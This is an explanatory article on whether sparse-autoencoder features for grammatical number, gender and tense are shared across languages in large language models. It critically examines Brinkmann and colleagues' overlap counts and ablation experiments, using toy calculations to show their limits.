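# Shared sparse-autoencoder features for grammatical number, gender and tense across languages

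## Grammatical categories and how a model might store them

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To write acceptable French, German or Hindi, it has to choose word forms that fit each language's grammar. Some grammatical distinctions recur across languages. For example, English *dogs*, French *chiens* and Turkish *köpekler* are all plural. Researchers have therefore studied whether models store "plural" in one place for all these languages or separately for each. Much of the recent work uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large dictionary of directions, called dictionary features or simply features. Several studies report single features that respond to plural, masculine or past tense in many languages.

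The significance of a reported shared feature depends on how much the languages already have in common, which varies considerably from one part of grammar to another.

### Number, gender and tense

A grammatical category is something like number, gender or tense. A value is one of its settings: plural, feminine, past. Kibort, in *Typology of grammatical features*, insists on keeping the two apart, since "gender" in ordinary usage can mean either the whole category or one of the classes inside it. (Linguists often call a category a "feature". That collides with the dictionary sense of the word, so "category" is the safer term for number or gender.)

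Agreement is the rule by which one word's form depends on another's, as in *the dog barks* but *the dogs bark*. The noun carries the value and the verb has to match it. Kibort points out that a noun's gender is normally fixed, whereas its number is chosen each time the noun is used. In many familiar languages, tense takes no part in agreement; the speaker chooses it to suit the meaning of the clause. One test item in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) begins "When Mary was in the bed, she" and has *slept* as the right continuation. This is a fair test of whether two clauses keep to the same time, but it doesn't test agreement in the linguist's sense.

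Number is the easiest category to compare. Kibort and Corbett, in *Number*, define it as the category that encodes quantification over the entities or events a noun denotes. In French it shows on the article, the noun and the verb (*le docteur est*, *les docteurs sont*). German *Schauspieler*, "actor", looks the same in the singular and the plural, so only the article and verb show number (*der Schauspieler ist*, *die Schauspieler sind*). Turkish adds a suffix, as in *hemşire*, "nurse", and *hemşireler*, "nurses", and Haspelmath, in *Occurrence of Nominal Plurality*, lists the Turkish plural as obligatory on all nouns. The verb can take a plural ending too, though Turkish speakers often leave it off when the subject is a plural noun. In Mandarin Chinese, by contrast, plural marking is optional and confined to nouns for humans, according to Haspelmath. Baerman and Brown, in *Syncretism in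 Verbal Person/Number Marking*, record no marking of the subject's person or number on the Mandarin verb, so a model cannot make an agreement error there like writing *barks* for *bark*.

Where agreement exists, researchers test it with minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the value being tested. The largest collection, *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), has 128,321 pairs in 101 languages. Subject-verb number agreement has by far the widest coverage, with 90 languages. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* acknowledges a strong tilt towards the Indo-European family, which includes English, French, German and Hindi.

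Gender is harder, partly because the word is misleading. In *Number of Genders*, a chapter of an online atlas of the world's grammars, Corbett defines gender by agreement, so a language has it only if nouns of different types require different forms in *other* words. Separate words for boys and girls aren't enough, since Kanuri, a language of Nigeria, has them but has no gender. A noun's own ending doesn't determine its gender either. Russian *djadja*, "uncle", ends in -*a* like many feminine nouns but takes masculine agreement. By this test French has two genders, German has three, and Turkish and Mandarin have none, like somewhat over half of the 256 languages on Corbett's map. English barely qualifies because it shows gender only in pronouns (*the girl ... she*), which is rare among the world's languages.

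Experiments on models must also distinguish the gender of a person from the class of a noun. (Corbett treats "gender" and "noun class" as two traditions' names for much the same thing; here the terms mark where the value comes from.) In "Mary ... she", the pronoun follows from who Mary is. But nothing about tables explains why French *table* is feminine and German *Tisch* is masculine, so a speaker or a model has to learn the class of each noun. The two can conflict in a single word, as in German *Mädchen*, "girl", which is neuter. The minimal pairs for gender in Brinkmann and colleagues' translation tests cover only the gender of people, using personal names followed by *he* or *she*, *il* or *elle*, *er* or *sie*. A feature that stood for "female person" could pass all of these tests without representing the gender of nouns like *table*.

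Hindi verbs also agree in gender and number, but not always with the subject. Udaar, Kaur and Chandra (2014), in *Revisiting Morphological Ergativity in Hindi-Urdu*, give the pair *laṛkā roṭī khātā hai*, "the boy eats bread", and *laṛke-ne roṭī khāyī hai*, "the boy has eaten bread". The verb *khātā* is masculine, agreeing with "boy". In the perfective aspect, which presents an event as complete, the subject takes the ending -*ne* and no longer controls the verb, so *khāyī* is feminine, agreeing with "bread". Some verbs, including "fall" and "bring", take a subject without -*ne* even in the perfective. A model could therefore use the same feature for "feminine" in French and Hindi and still need a different procedure for working out which noun the verb agrees with.

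*The Past Tense*, by Dahl and Velupillai, describes the English contrast between *is* and *was* as a difference in whether the sentence is about the moment of speech or an earlier time. French has *marche* and *marchait*, "walks" and "was walking"; Turkish has *arıyor* and *aradı*, "is calling" and "called". Of the 222 languages in the survey, 88 don't mark the past at all, though Europeans tend to think of this marking as a necessary part of grammar. Mandarin has no tense morphemes, but its speakers still arrive at consistent readings of when things happened, as *Temporal Information in Sentences of Mandarin* explains. Yagua has the richest system in Dahl and Velupillai's sample, with five degrees of pastness and different suffixes for this morning and yesterday. A single past feature shared across languages could cover, at most, what Yagua's five pasts have in common with the English past.

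### From neurons to dictionary features

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3-8B, one of the two models that Brinkmann and colleagues studied, this vector has 4,096 numbers. Halfway up the stack, the vector at *dogs* may encode that the word is a noun, that it is plural, that the text is English, that the topic is animals, and much else that later layers need.

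The obvious place to look for "plural" would be one of those 4,096 numbers. The word *neuron* can mean a unit inside a layer's feed-forward block (the MLP), but *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) mentions that people also use it for any single entry of any activation vector.

Neurons in either sense are often hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic (2023) describes a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Brinkmann and colleagues cite another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

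The usual explanation for this untidiness is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible if only a few features are present at any moment and the network can tolerate some interference. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and collaborators observed this in tiny artificial networks. As features became rarer in the data, neurons went from having one meaning to having several, though they were unsure how much of the detail would carry over to real models. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the architecture fixes the coordinate axes and training picks the directions, so the two need not line up. It adds that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. Singular and plural turn up in nearly every English sentence, so by that reasoning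 grammar might be among the features less affected by superposition.

An SAE gives up on the axes and searches for the directions. It writes each activation vector as

x = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + ε(x)

where

- x is the activation vector, a list of d numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B);
- b is a fixed vector of the same length, the same for every token, which serves as a starting point;
- vᵢ is the direction belonging to feature number i, again d numbers, scaled so that the vector has length one;
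- fᵢ(x) is a single number, zero or positive, that gives the strength of feature i on this token;
- Σᵢ means that the products fᵢ(x) vᵢ are added up over the whole dictionary;
- ε(x) is the error, whatever part of x the dictionary fails to rebuild.

"Sparse" refers to the fᵢ(x), nearly all of which are zero on any given token. To compute them, the standard SAE subtracts b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset and sets anything negative to zero. Training minimizes the size of the error plus a constant λ times the sum of all the fᵢ(x). A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. Because this penalty also distorts the strengths of the features that remain, Brinkmann and colleagues used a "gated" variant, in which one set of weights determines which features are on and another how strongly. Their dictionaries have eight features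 for every dimension of x, 32,768 in total. Training uses no grammatical labels, so researchers find out only afterwards that a feature is active on plurals, for example.

In a toy example, the residual stream has two numbers and the dictionary has three features: v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) for plural, v₂ = (0.8, −0.6) for past and v₃ = (−1, 0) for feminine. b is (1, 1), and each fᵢ(x) is the component of x − b along vᵢ, or zero if that component is negative.

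Suppose the vector at *dogs* is (4, 5), so that x − b is (3, 4). The plural direction gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, past gives 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and feminine gives −3, which becomes 0. Only plural is on, at strength 5, and b + 5v₁ reconstructs (4, 5) exactly. If the vector at *barked* is (5, −2), the same sums give 5 for past and 0 for the others. The first coordinate, which is a single neuron, is 1 when no feature is on, 4 at *dogs* and 5 at *barked*, and it falls when feminine is on. Anyone studying that neuron by itself would call it polysemantic, even though each of the three directions has one meaning.

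Errors appear when two features are on together. For French *chanteuses*, "female singers", let plural be at 5 and feminine at 2, which makes the vector (2, 5) and x − b equal to (1, 4). The sums now give plural at 3.8 and feminine at zero, so the dictionary understates the plural and omits the feminine. The remainder, (−1.28, 0.96), goes into the error. This interference occurs because three directions share two dimensions. A real model has far more room, with thousands of dimensions, but its dictionary is still a trained approximation and may split or merge directions in ways the model does not.

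### Shared, separate or mixed

A dictionary could represent a grammatical value such as plural across languages in three ways. With full sharing, one feature serves every language that has a plural. With full separation, English, French, Turkish and other languages with a plural each have a language-specific feature that matters only in that language. With a mixture, some features matter in two or more languages and others in only one, and related languages would probably share more. Three kinds of experiment can help distinguish these possibilities: comparing lists of important features between languages, ablation (setting a feature to zero to see what is lost) and steering (forcing a feature to a chosen strength while the model writes).

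| | Overlap of the top features in two languages | Ablation of the plural features found in French | Steering with a plural feature found in French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sharing | Nearly complete | Plural suffers as badly in Turkish or Hindi as in French | Plural forms appear in whatever language the model is writing |
| Full separation | No better than chance | Only French suffers | No effect on the number of German or Turkish words |
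| Mixture | Partial, higher for related languages | Some damage in most languages, most of it in French and its relatives | Works in several languages, with uneven success |

The predictions are less clear-cut than the table makes them look. Two random sets of 32 features from a dictionary of 32,768 would share only 1/32 of a feature on average, so overlap above chance is easy to get and rules out only full separation. Full sharing need not produce complete overlap either, because a list of fixed length fills up with weak and accidental entries once the important features run out. Ablation results depend on what is damaged. If ablating features damages a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value off the activations, this shows what information the probe uses, but the model itself may choose its verb forms by other means.

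Plural nouns mostly stand for several things and past-tense verbs mostly describe earlier events, so a feature active on plurals in twenty languages might track the meaning "several" and have little to do with grammar. A Mandarin sentence about three dogs would help distinguish these possibilities, since it refers to several dogs without using a plural form. Noun class would be an even better test, because a feature that followed meaning alone could not explain why the word for "table" is feminine in French (*la table*) and masculine in German (*der Tisch*).

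### The first counts, in neurons

Before dictionaries came into use, researchers asked the same question about neurons. In the largest of these studies, *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) examined multilingual BERT (m-BERT) and two sizes of a similar model, XLM-R. All three are masked language models, which fill in a hidden word from the text on both sides. The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection with grammatical annotations for every word, and covered 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories.

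For each combination of language and category, the authors trained a probe to classify words and to identify which neurons (entries in the model's last-layer vector) were useful for doing so. They then selected the 50 most informative neurons greedily, adding one at a time. Training and test words came from different dictionary entries, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorising vocabulary. For every pair of languages, they counted how many of the 50 neurons were shared and used a permutation test, corrected for the many comparisons, to decide whether the overlap was greater than expected by chance.

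On average about 20% of the neurons overlapped, or ten out of 50. Two random sets of 50 from the 768 entries of an m-BERT vector would have about three in common, so the average is roughly three times chance and a long way from identity. The share of language pairs with statistically significant overlap differed sharply between categories:

| Category | Language pairs | m-BERT | XLM-R-base | XLM-R-large |
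|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

Stańczak and colleagues found that number clearly had the most neuron overlap between languages in all three models, while mood, aspect and case had little. Categories with more values generally had less overlap, though number and person were exceptions. Languages in the same branch, such as Slavic or Romance, shared more neurons than unrelated languages, and languages with more training text also shared more.

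The paper also concludes that bigger models share less, and suggests that a small model has to reuse what it has. The results for gender and tense fit this conclusion, but for number the share of significant pairs rises from 51% in the smaller XLM-R to 74% in the larger. Some of that rise may occur because the larger model has 1,024 entries per vector, which makes random overlap rarer, so a given overlap count passes the significance test more easily.

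Taken at face value, this evidence favours a mixture, but counting shared neurons is an imprecise way to tell whether languages share a representation. In the toy example above, plural and past point at right angles to each other but use the same two neurons, so a count would show complete overlap. Two languages could likewise store "plural" in different directions across the same neurons. The study also contains no interventions, so it shows where a probe can find the information but not whether the model uses it. Adding interventions would not have been simple, because altering a polysemantic neuron also disturbs unrelated things. Brinkmann and colleagues moved to dictionary features for this reason, expecting them to be easier to interpret and to alter one at a time.

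Neurons may still prove to be a useful unit of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computation as SAE features, and they trace circuits directly in those neurons. But these neurons are inside the feed-forward blocks, whereas Stańczak and colleagues counted last-layer entries, so the new result does not make the 2022 overlap figures easier to interpret.

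## Counting the features that probes rely on in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues did a similar count using dictionary features instead of neurons. For each language and grammatical value, they listed the 32 features that contribute most to a probe's decision, then compared the lists across languages. For some values, the overlap reaches about 50%.

Brinkmann and colleagues did this for two models with very different training text. Over 90% of Llama-3-8B's was English, whereas Aya-23-8B was designed for 23 languages. They suspected that an imbalance between languages, which many earlier developers had tried to avoid, might be harmless or even helpful. A model that has learned one language in depth may form more robust abstractions and extend them to other languages, while a model trained equally on many languages may start with separate representations and never merge them.

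### From sentences to probes

The study covers Aya's 23 languages. Fifteen are Indo-European, among them English, French, Russian, Persian and Hindi. The other eight are Arabic, Hebrew, Turkish, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The sentences come from Universal Dependencies, the same annotated collection that Stańczak and colleagues used. Brinkmann and colleagues kept only categories annotated in at least six languages. They report results for 14 values: four cases (nominative, accusative, genitive and dative), masculine and feminine, singular and plural, the three persons, present and past tense, and negative polarity (the marking of negation).

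Each sentence goes through the model as far as the end of layer 16, halfway up the stack. The authors add up the residual-stream vectors of all its tokens, so that a sentence of any length becomes a single list of 4,096 numbers, and fit a logistic regression to the sums. The resulting probe computes a score

z = w · (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) + c

where

- z is the score for a value such as plural, and a higher score makes that value more likely;
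- x₁ to xₙ are the vectors at the sentence's n tokens;
- w is a list of 4,096 learned weights, and the dot means that matching entries are multiplied and the products added up;
- c is a learned constant.

Each combination of category and language, such as number in French or number in Turkish, has its own probe. Each probe is trained on only one language, so nothing in its training favours features that also work in other languages.

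For each model, the authors trained one gated SAE on the same layer and used its dictionary for all the languages. The training data was 250 million tokens of The Pile, a mostly English text collection. Within a model, a given feature number therefore refers to the same direction in French and in Turkish, but feature numbers don't correspond between the two models. Because the training text was mostly English, the dictionary may lack directions specific to Turkish or Hindi, which could raise the measured overlap.

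### Scoring features by their effect on the probe

The method for finding out which of the 32,768 features a probe relies on comes from *Sparse Feature Circuits* by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024). It is based on the indirect effect, the change in an output measure when one internal component changes and the input stays the same:

IE = m(x_clean | do(a = a_patch)) − m(x_clean)

where

- m is the output measure;
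- x_clean is the original input;
- a is the component under test, here the strength of one feature;
- a_patch is the strength that this feature has on a second, reference input;
- do(a = a_patch) means that the researcher overwrites a with that value partway through the computation.

In an example from Marks and colleagues, the original input is "The teacher", the reference is "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of *are* minus the log-probability of *is*. If overwriting a single feature raises m sharply, the choice between *is* and *are* depends heavily on that feature.

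An exact calculation, known as activation patching, needs a new run of the model for every feature. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from two forward runs and one backward run. It takes the slope of m with respect to the feature's strength, measured at the original input, and multiplies it by the size of the change:

ÎE = (slope of m at a_clean) × (a_patch − a_clean)

Here a_clean is the feature's strength on the original input. Attribution patching goes wrong if the slope changes as a falls. Suppose m rises by 1 for every unit of a until a reaches 4.5, and stays flat after that. Lowering a from 10 to 0 then reduces m by 4.5, but attribution patching gives an effect of zero because the slope at a = 10 is zero.

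Integrated gradients, the variant that Brinkmann and colleagues used, takes the slope at ten points between the reference and the original and averages them:

ÎE = (1/10) × Σ_α (slope of m at α·a_clean + (1 − α)·a_patch) × (a_patch − a_clean)

with α running through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. In the example, the ten points are a = 0, 1, 2, … 9. The slope is 1 at five of them and 0 at the other five, so the estimate is 0.5 × (−10) = −5, close to the true −4.5. (The published formula omits the division by ten. That multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone.)

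Marks and colleagues applied these formulas to a model's own choice of verb. For the overlap count, Brinkmann and colleagues instead used the probe's score z as the output measure. Treebank sentences have no singular or plural counterpart to use as the reference input. Marks and colleagues set the feature to zero in such cases. Brinkmann and colleagues don't say what they did, but zero is the obvious choice.

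With a probe as the target, the calculation is much simpler than the formulas suggest. The probe reads the same layer that the dictionary rebuilds, and z is just a weighted sum, so the slope for feature i is w · vᵢ wherever one measures it. Setting the feature to zero changes z by exactly

−(w · vᵢ) × Fᵢ

where Fᵢ is the feature's strength added up over all the tokens in the sentence. Activation patching, attribution patching and integrated gradients all give this same number. A feature gets a high score if it is strong in the sentences and its direction lines up well with the probe's weights.

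The scores therefore also don't depend on layers 17 to 32, which lead from this representation to a choice of the next word. The top features, which Brinkmann and colleagues call "causally relevant", do affect the probe's output, but the calculation doesn't show whether the model would write anything different without them.

The toy dictionary from the previous section shows how a list can include irrelevant features. Its plural direction was (0.6, 0.8) and its past direction (0.8, −0.6). Suppose a probe for plural has weights (1, 0.5). In *The dogs chased the cats*, suppose the plural feature has strength 5 at *dogs* and 4 at *cats*, and the past feature has strength 5 at *chased*. The slope is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 for the plural feature and 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the past feature, so removing the plural feature lowers the score by 9 and removing the past feature lowers it by 2.5. The past feature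 therefore comes second in the list for plural, even though it has nothing to do with number. A real probe could learn such weights if the treebank's plural sentences were in the past tense more often than its other sentences.

Brinkmann and colleagues found that a small fraction of the features accounts for most of the effect on the probes, while many others have small effects. For each language and value, they kept only the 32 features with the largest effects. Some of those 32 may well be like the past feature in the toy example.

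### The size of the overlap

Overlap is intersection over union, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 32 that share k features contain 64 − k different features, so their overlap is k / (64 − k). If they share 21, the overlap is 21/43, or 49%, so an overlap of 50% means that about two thirds of each list is shared. On the same scale, the ten shared neurons out of 50 that Stańczak and colleagues found would be 10/90, or 11%. The 11% is an average over many categories, though, while 50% is the top of the range for the dictionary features.

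Overlap was greater for categories that more of the languages have, such as number. The neuron study also found more overlap for number. For gender, Brinkmann and colleagues single out feature 22860, which is among the most influential features in all 15 languages that inflect for gender. They don't describe what it responds to. It could respond to the gender of people, to masculine and feminine words of every kind, or to something that tends to accompany them.

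Brinkmann and colleagues show examples from Llama-3-8B for plural and past tense. They label feature 31536 "plural nouns" and illustrate it with sentences in four languages that mark the plural in different ways: English *students*, German *Frauen* ("women"), Finnish *taiteilijat* ("artists") and Indonesian *lelaki-lelaki* ("men"), which repeats the whole noun. Finnish isn't among the 23 languages, so the feature seems to extend to at least one language that wasn't used to select it. Feature 10710, "past tense", has examples in English, German, Dutch and Finnish. The examples are few and hand-picked, and all the plural nouns in them refer to several people, so they don't show whether the plural feature responds to grammar or to the meaning "several".

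Most features on the lists are much less widely shared. The number of languages in which a feature is influential roughly follows a power law, meaning that each doubling of the number of languages divides the count of features by about the same factor. If 100 features mattered in one language only and the factor were three, about 33 would matter in two languages, 11 in four and 4 in eight. Most features that matter in at least two languages would then matter in only a handful. But Brinkmann and colleagues found that most values also have several features shared across nearly all the languages where the value could be tested.

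This distribution makes it important to know how the authors combined the lists of more than two languages into one percentage, which they don't specify. Suppose a value is found in 15 languages, 21 features are on every list, and each language fills its remaining 11 places with features that no other language uses. Any two lists then overlap by 21/43, or 49%. But the 15 lists together contain 21 + 15 × 11 = 186 different features, of which only 21 are on every list, so the overlap across all 15 is 11%.

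Brinkmann and colleagues observed more overlap for categories found in more languages, which hints that they averaged over pairs of languages. Comparing all the lists at once would tend to give those categories less overlap, since adding a language never enlarges the intersection and never shrinks the union. If they did use the stricter calculation and compared all the lists at once, the high result for number is even more impressive.

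A single percentage also doesn't show which languages share features. French and Spanish might have nearly identical lists while French and Korean have little in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) breaks overlap down by language pair for 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model. It uses the same overlap measure, which it calls Jaccard similarity, and finds particularly high scores among the Romance languages. It chose its candidate features for their association with languages, not with grammatical values, so the result doesn't directly apply to plural or past tense, but relatedness probably has a strong effect there too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of the field, recommends that multilingual studies report results for each language instead of only an average.

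The two models had similar overlap for most values, with a few exceptions such as negative polarity. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that training on unbalanced text produces grammatical abstractions that generalise across languages just as well as those from balanced text. The similar overlap is evidence against the worry that a mostly English model must handle each further language separately. It gives little support to their idea that imbalance helps, because Llama-3-8B should then show more overlap than Aya-23-8B. The comparison isn't a clean test of balance, because the models differ in other ways and both dictionaries were trained on the same mostly English text. If that text inflates the overlap, it may do so for both models and make them look more alike than they are.

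### How much overlap to expect anyway

Two random lists share an average of 1/32 of a feature (about 0.03), an overlap of about 0.05%. They would share even two features only about once in 2,000 comparisons, so 21 shared features is far more than chance would produce.

The baseline is much too easy to beat, however. A probe's list never comes from the whole dictionary at random, because a feature can score only if it is active in the treebank sentences. Many of the 32,768 features probably respond to things that seldom occur there, such as computer code or rare technical topics. Features that are active in a large share of sentences have a head start in every language. If only N features are active often enough to compete, two random lists of 32 share 32²/N of them on average:

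| Features in competition | Expected number in common | Approximate overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.03 | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.6% |
| 200 | 5.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 10.2 | 19% |
| 48 | 21.3 | 50% |

The pool is unlikely to be as small as 48, so this effect alone probably doesn't produce the highest overlaps. It could quite plausibly be a few hundred, though, in which case the first several shared features would not be evidence about grammar.

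The overlap between lists for different values, such as plural and past tense, is a harder baseline than random draws. These lists come from the same model, dictionary and treebanks, so any general advantage of frequent features should affect both. To check how specific the features are, Brinkmann and colleagues took the features on the lists of at least two languages for each value and measured the fraction that pairs of values shared. The mean was 13.9%, with a spread of 10.7 percentage points either way. For two lists of 32, an overlap of 13.9% would mean about eight shared features, 250 times as many as random draws from the full dictionary would give.

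The overlap of up to 50% for the same value in different languages is substantial compared with 13.9%, which suggests that a good part of what the languages share is specific to the value. But the two percentages aren't quite comparable, because the comparison between values uses sets pooled over languages, whereas the comparison between languages uses individual lists. Brinkmann and colleagues don't report a matched control, which would measure the overlap between the French list for plural and the Turkish list for past tense, and do the same for every other combination.

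Some overlaps are well above the average. Singular and masculine share 40.6% of their features, which isn't far below the highest overlap that any single value reaches across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this to words that express both at once. French *il* and Hebrew *hu*, both meaning "he", are masculine singular, and changing either the gender or the number changes the word. Adjectives in both languages also change form with the combination of gender and number. On this explanation, some of the shared features represent a combination such as "masculine singular". Such a feature could be active in both French and Hebrew, but it wouldn't be a shared representation of gender alone. It would have no obvious role in Turkish, which has a singular but no gender.

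The published count also doesn't estimate the highest overlap to expect between two languages. A researcher could estimate it by splitting the French treebank in half and training a separate probe for plural on each half. The two lists of 32 features would probably differ, because the weak entries near the bottom depend on which sentences are in the data. If the lists overlapped by only 60%, a 50% overlap between French and Turkish would be close to complete sharing. If they overlapped by 95%, the same 50% would allow for many language-specific features.

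Intersection over union also gives equal weight to the first and thirty-second features on a list. Two languages that share only their five strongest features have an overlap of 5/59, or 8%, even if the probes rely almost entirely on those five. The overlap rises to 49% for two languages that have different features in the first 11 places but the same 21 below them. Brinkmann and colleagues' ablation experiment partly addresses this problem, since it measures how much worse the probes perform without the shared features.

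### What adding up the tokens hides

The probe works on a sum over all the tokens, so it can detect that a sentence contains a plural without any information about the plural word's grammatical role. *The dog chases the cats* and *The dogs chase the cat* each contain one singular and one plural noun, so a probe that detects plurals should give a positive answer for both. But the verb has to agree with the subject, which is singular in the first sentence and plural in the second. A feature that was active on every plural noun would therefore be ideal for this probe but of no use, by itself, for choosing between *chases* and *chase*.

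The same is true of gender in Hindi, where the verb of *laṛke-ne roṭī khāyī hai* agrees with "bread", not "boy". A probe for feminine can succeed if any feminine word contributes to the sum, but the model must identify which noun controls the verb. The overlap count gives no information about that step.

Summing the vectors instead of averaging them also gives the probe information about sentence length. A longer sentence has more vectors in its sum and is more likely to contain any given grammatical value. If half of all French nouns were feminine, a sentence with two nouns would have a one in four chance of containing no feminine noun, and a sentence with six nouns would have a one in 64 chance. Sentences without a feminine noun would therefore mostly be short, even in a training set with equal numbers of sentences with and without one. A probe could use this correlation through any feature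 that is active on most tokens, and such a feature would appear on the lists of many languages without representing gender.

Such features would also appear on the lists for other values, so the modest average overlap of 13.9% between values suggests that they don't dominate the lists. They could still account for some of the 40.6% overlap between singular and masculine. In French or Italian, nearly every longer sentence contains both values, and the few sentences that lack one are likely to be short. The count can't distinguish this explanation from Brinkmann and colleagues', which is based on words like *il*.

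Minimal pairs avoid most of these difficulties because the two sentences have nearly the same length, the same topic and the same words apart from the one contrast. For multilingual work, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* recommends first deciding whether language, script, tense or meaning should vary, then matching the content where possible and using minimal grammatical contrasts. Treebank sentences are ordinary text with a wide range of constructions, but a French treebank and a Turkish one differ in content as well as language.

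Later work sometimes overstates what the count shows. For example, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites Brinkmann and colleagues for "feature-circuits" shared across languages. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a behaviour, such as choosing a plural verb, but the overlap count only covers features at one layer, not the connections between them. Brinkmann and colleagues also note informally that some features with a large effect on a probe did not have a similar effect on the text the model generated.

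## What ablating shared features does to the probes

The overlap count doesn't show whether a probe depends mostly on the features that languages share or on the ones they don't, so Brinkmann and colleagues tested this by ablation, setting groups of features to zero and measuring how often the probes were still right. Removing all the shared features reduced the average accuracy of the Llama-3-8B probes to 61%, which the paper's abstract calls near chance.

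### The three ablations

In this experiment, a feature counts as shared if it is on the top-32 lists of at least two languages. The experiment compared three ablations with the intact probes. The first removed the features on only one language's list, the second removed every shared feature, and the third removed only the most widely shared quarter, termed "massively multilingual". For the third ablation, the shared features were ranked by the number of languages in which each was influential and by the average size of its effect.

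Removing the top quarter of shared features lowered the accuracy of the Llama-3-8B probes to 64%. Removing four times as many lowered it by only three more percentage points. The paper shows the intact accuracy, the result for unshared features and the results for Aya-23-8B in a bar chart, without stating the exact values. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the models detect grammatical values through shared rather than language-specific representations, which implies that removing the unshared features lowered accuracy much less. An earlier version of the paper included only the two ablations of shared features and gave 67% instead of 64% for the top quarter.

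The paper doesn't state the chance level either. Chance is 50% for a yes-or-no question with equal numbers of yes and no sentences, so 61% would still be noticeably better than guessing. But if 60% of the test sentences contained a plural, a probe that always answered yes would score 60%, and 61% would be hardly any better. An average over languages and values can also combine very different results, such as 50% for number and 72% for case.

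The paper also doesn't give the number of features removed, but the length of the lists implies a maximum. Fifteen of the languages have gender, and each has a list of 32 features for a value such as feminine, which makes 15 × 32 = 480 places. A shared feature takes up at least two places, so that value can have at most 240 shared features, with 60 in the top quarter. The true numbers must be lower, because some features are on nearly all the lists.

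### Removing terms from a sum

Each feature's effect on the probe, (w · vᵢ) × Fᵢ, is one term in the probe's score:

z = r + Σᵢ (w · vᵢ) × Fᵢ

Here r is everything that doesn't come from a feature: the probe's bias, the dictionary's decoder bias and the reconstruction error.

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The probe's answer is yes if this is above 0.5, which happens when z is above zero. Setting a group of features to zero deletes their terms and leaves the rest of the sum alone. (This assumes that the reconstruction error stays in place, as it does when the authors steer the model.)

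Suppose a probe for plural receives a sentence with a plural noun. Features A, B and C contribute 3.0, 1.5 and −0.5 to the probe's score, and everything else adds up to −2.0. The score is 2.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

| Features removed | Score | Probability of plural | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.88 | Yes |
| A | −1.0 | 0.27 | No |
| B | 0.5 | 0.62 | Yes |
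| C | 2.5 | 0.92 | Yes |
| A and B | −2.5 | 0.08 | No |

The effects of removing features add up, so removing feature A lowers the probe's score by 3.0 whether or not feature B is still present. Anyone with the stored activations, the dictionary and the probe's weights could calculate every accuracy in the experiment without running the model again.

Accuracy depends only on which side of zero the score falls, so it can stay the same even when evidence is lost. Removing B takes away much of the evidence for a plural, but the answer remains correct.

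It can also exaggerate a loss. Suppose a second sentence has no plural, and A contributes nothing to its score, B contributes 0.5 and C contributes −0.5. With the same −2.0 from everything else, the score is −2.0 and the probe correctly predicts no plural. With A removed from both sentences, the first scores −1.0 and the second still scores −2.0. The probe then predicts no plural for both, so its accuracy is 50%, the same as chance. But the sentence with the plural still has the higher score, and a probe with its cut-off at −1.5 would classify both correctly.

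An accuracy of 61% therefore doesn't show that the ablated activations contain little information about the grammatical value, because the old probe's cut-off may be in the wrong place. Training a new probe on the ablated activations would settle this.

### Features chosen for their effect on the probe

Ablating a feature subtracts (w · vᵢ) × Fᵢ, the same quantity used to select the top 32 features. The probe was trained with those terms present, so removing the largest ones is almost certain to make it worse, whatever the features represent and whether the probe detects a grammatical category or a topic such as football.

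In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) had warned about a similar circularity in research on neurons. Researchers commonly ranked neurons with a probe, then judged the ranking by how well the same probe did with only the top-ranked neurons. To separate probe quality from ranking quality, Antverg and Belinkov tested two kinds of probe with rankings from three methods, along with reversed and random rankings. They worked mainly with m-BERT and covered nine languages and 13 grammatical attributes.

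In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, every proper ranking of neurons beat the random one, which in turn beat every reversed one. In the rest, one kind of probe did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other kind did with its best ranking. Removing features is slightly different from keeping only the top neurons, but in both cases the accuracy depends partly on the probe.

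A control task can measure that part. In probing research, this is a task with arbitrary labels, which a probe can solve only by memorising. *CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark of methods for finding directions that influence a model's grammatical behaviour, adapted the idea to interventions. The most effective method, which learns the direction to alter, could also make a model produce arbitrary input-output pairings. Its lead over the other methods shrank after a correction for this.

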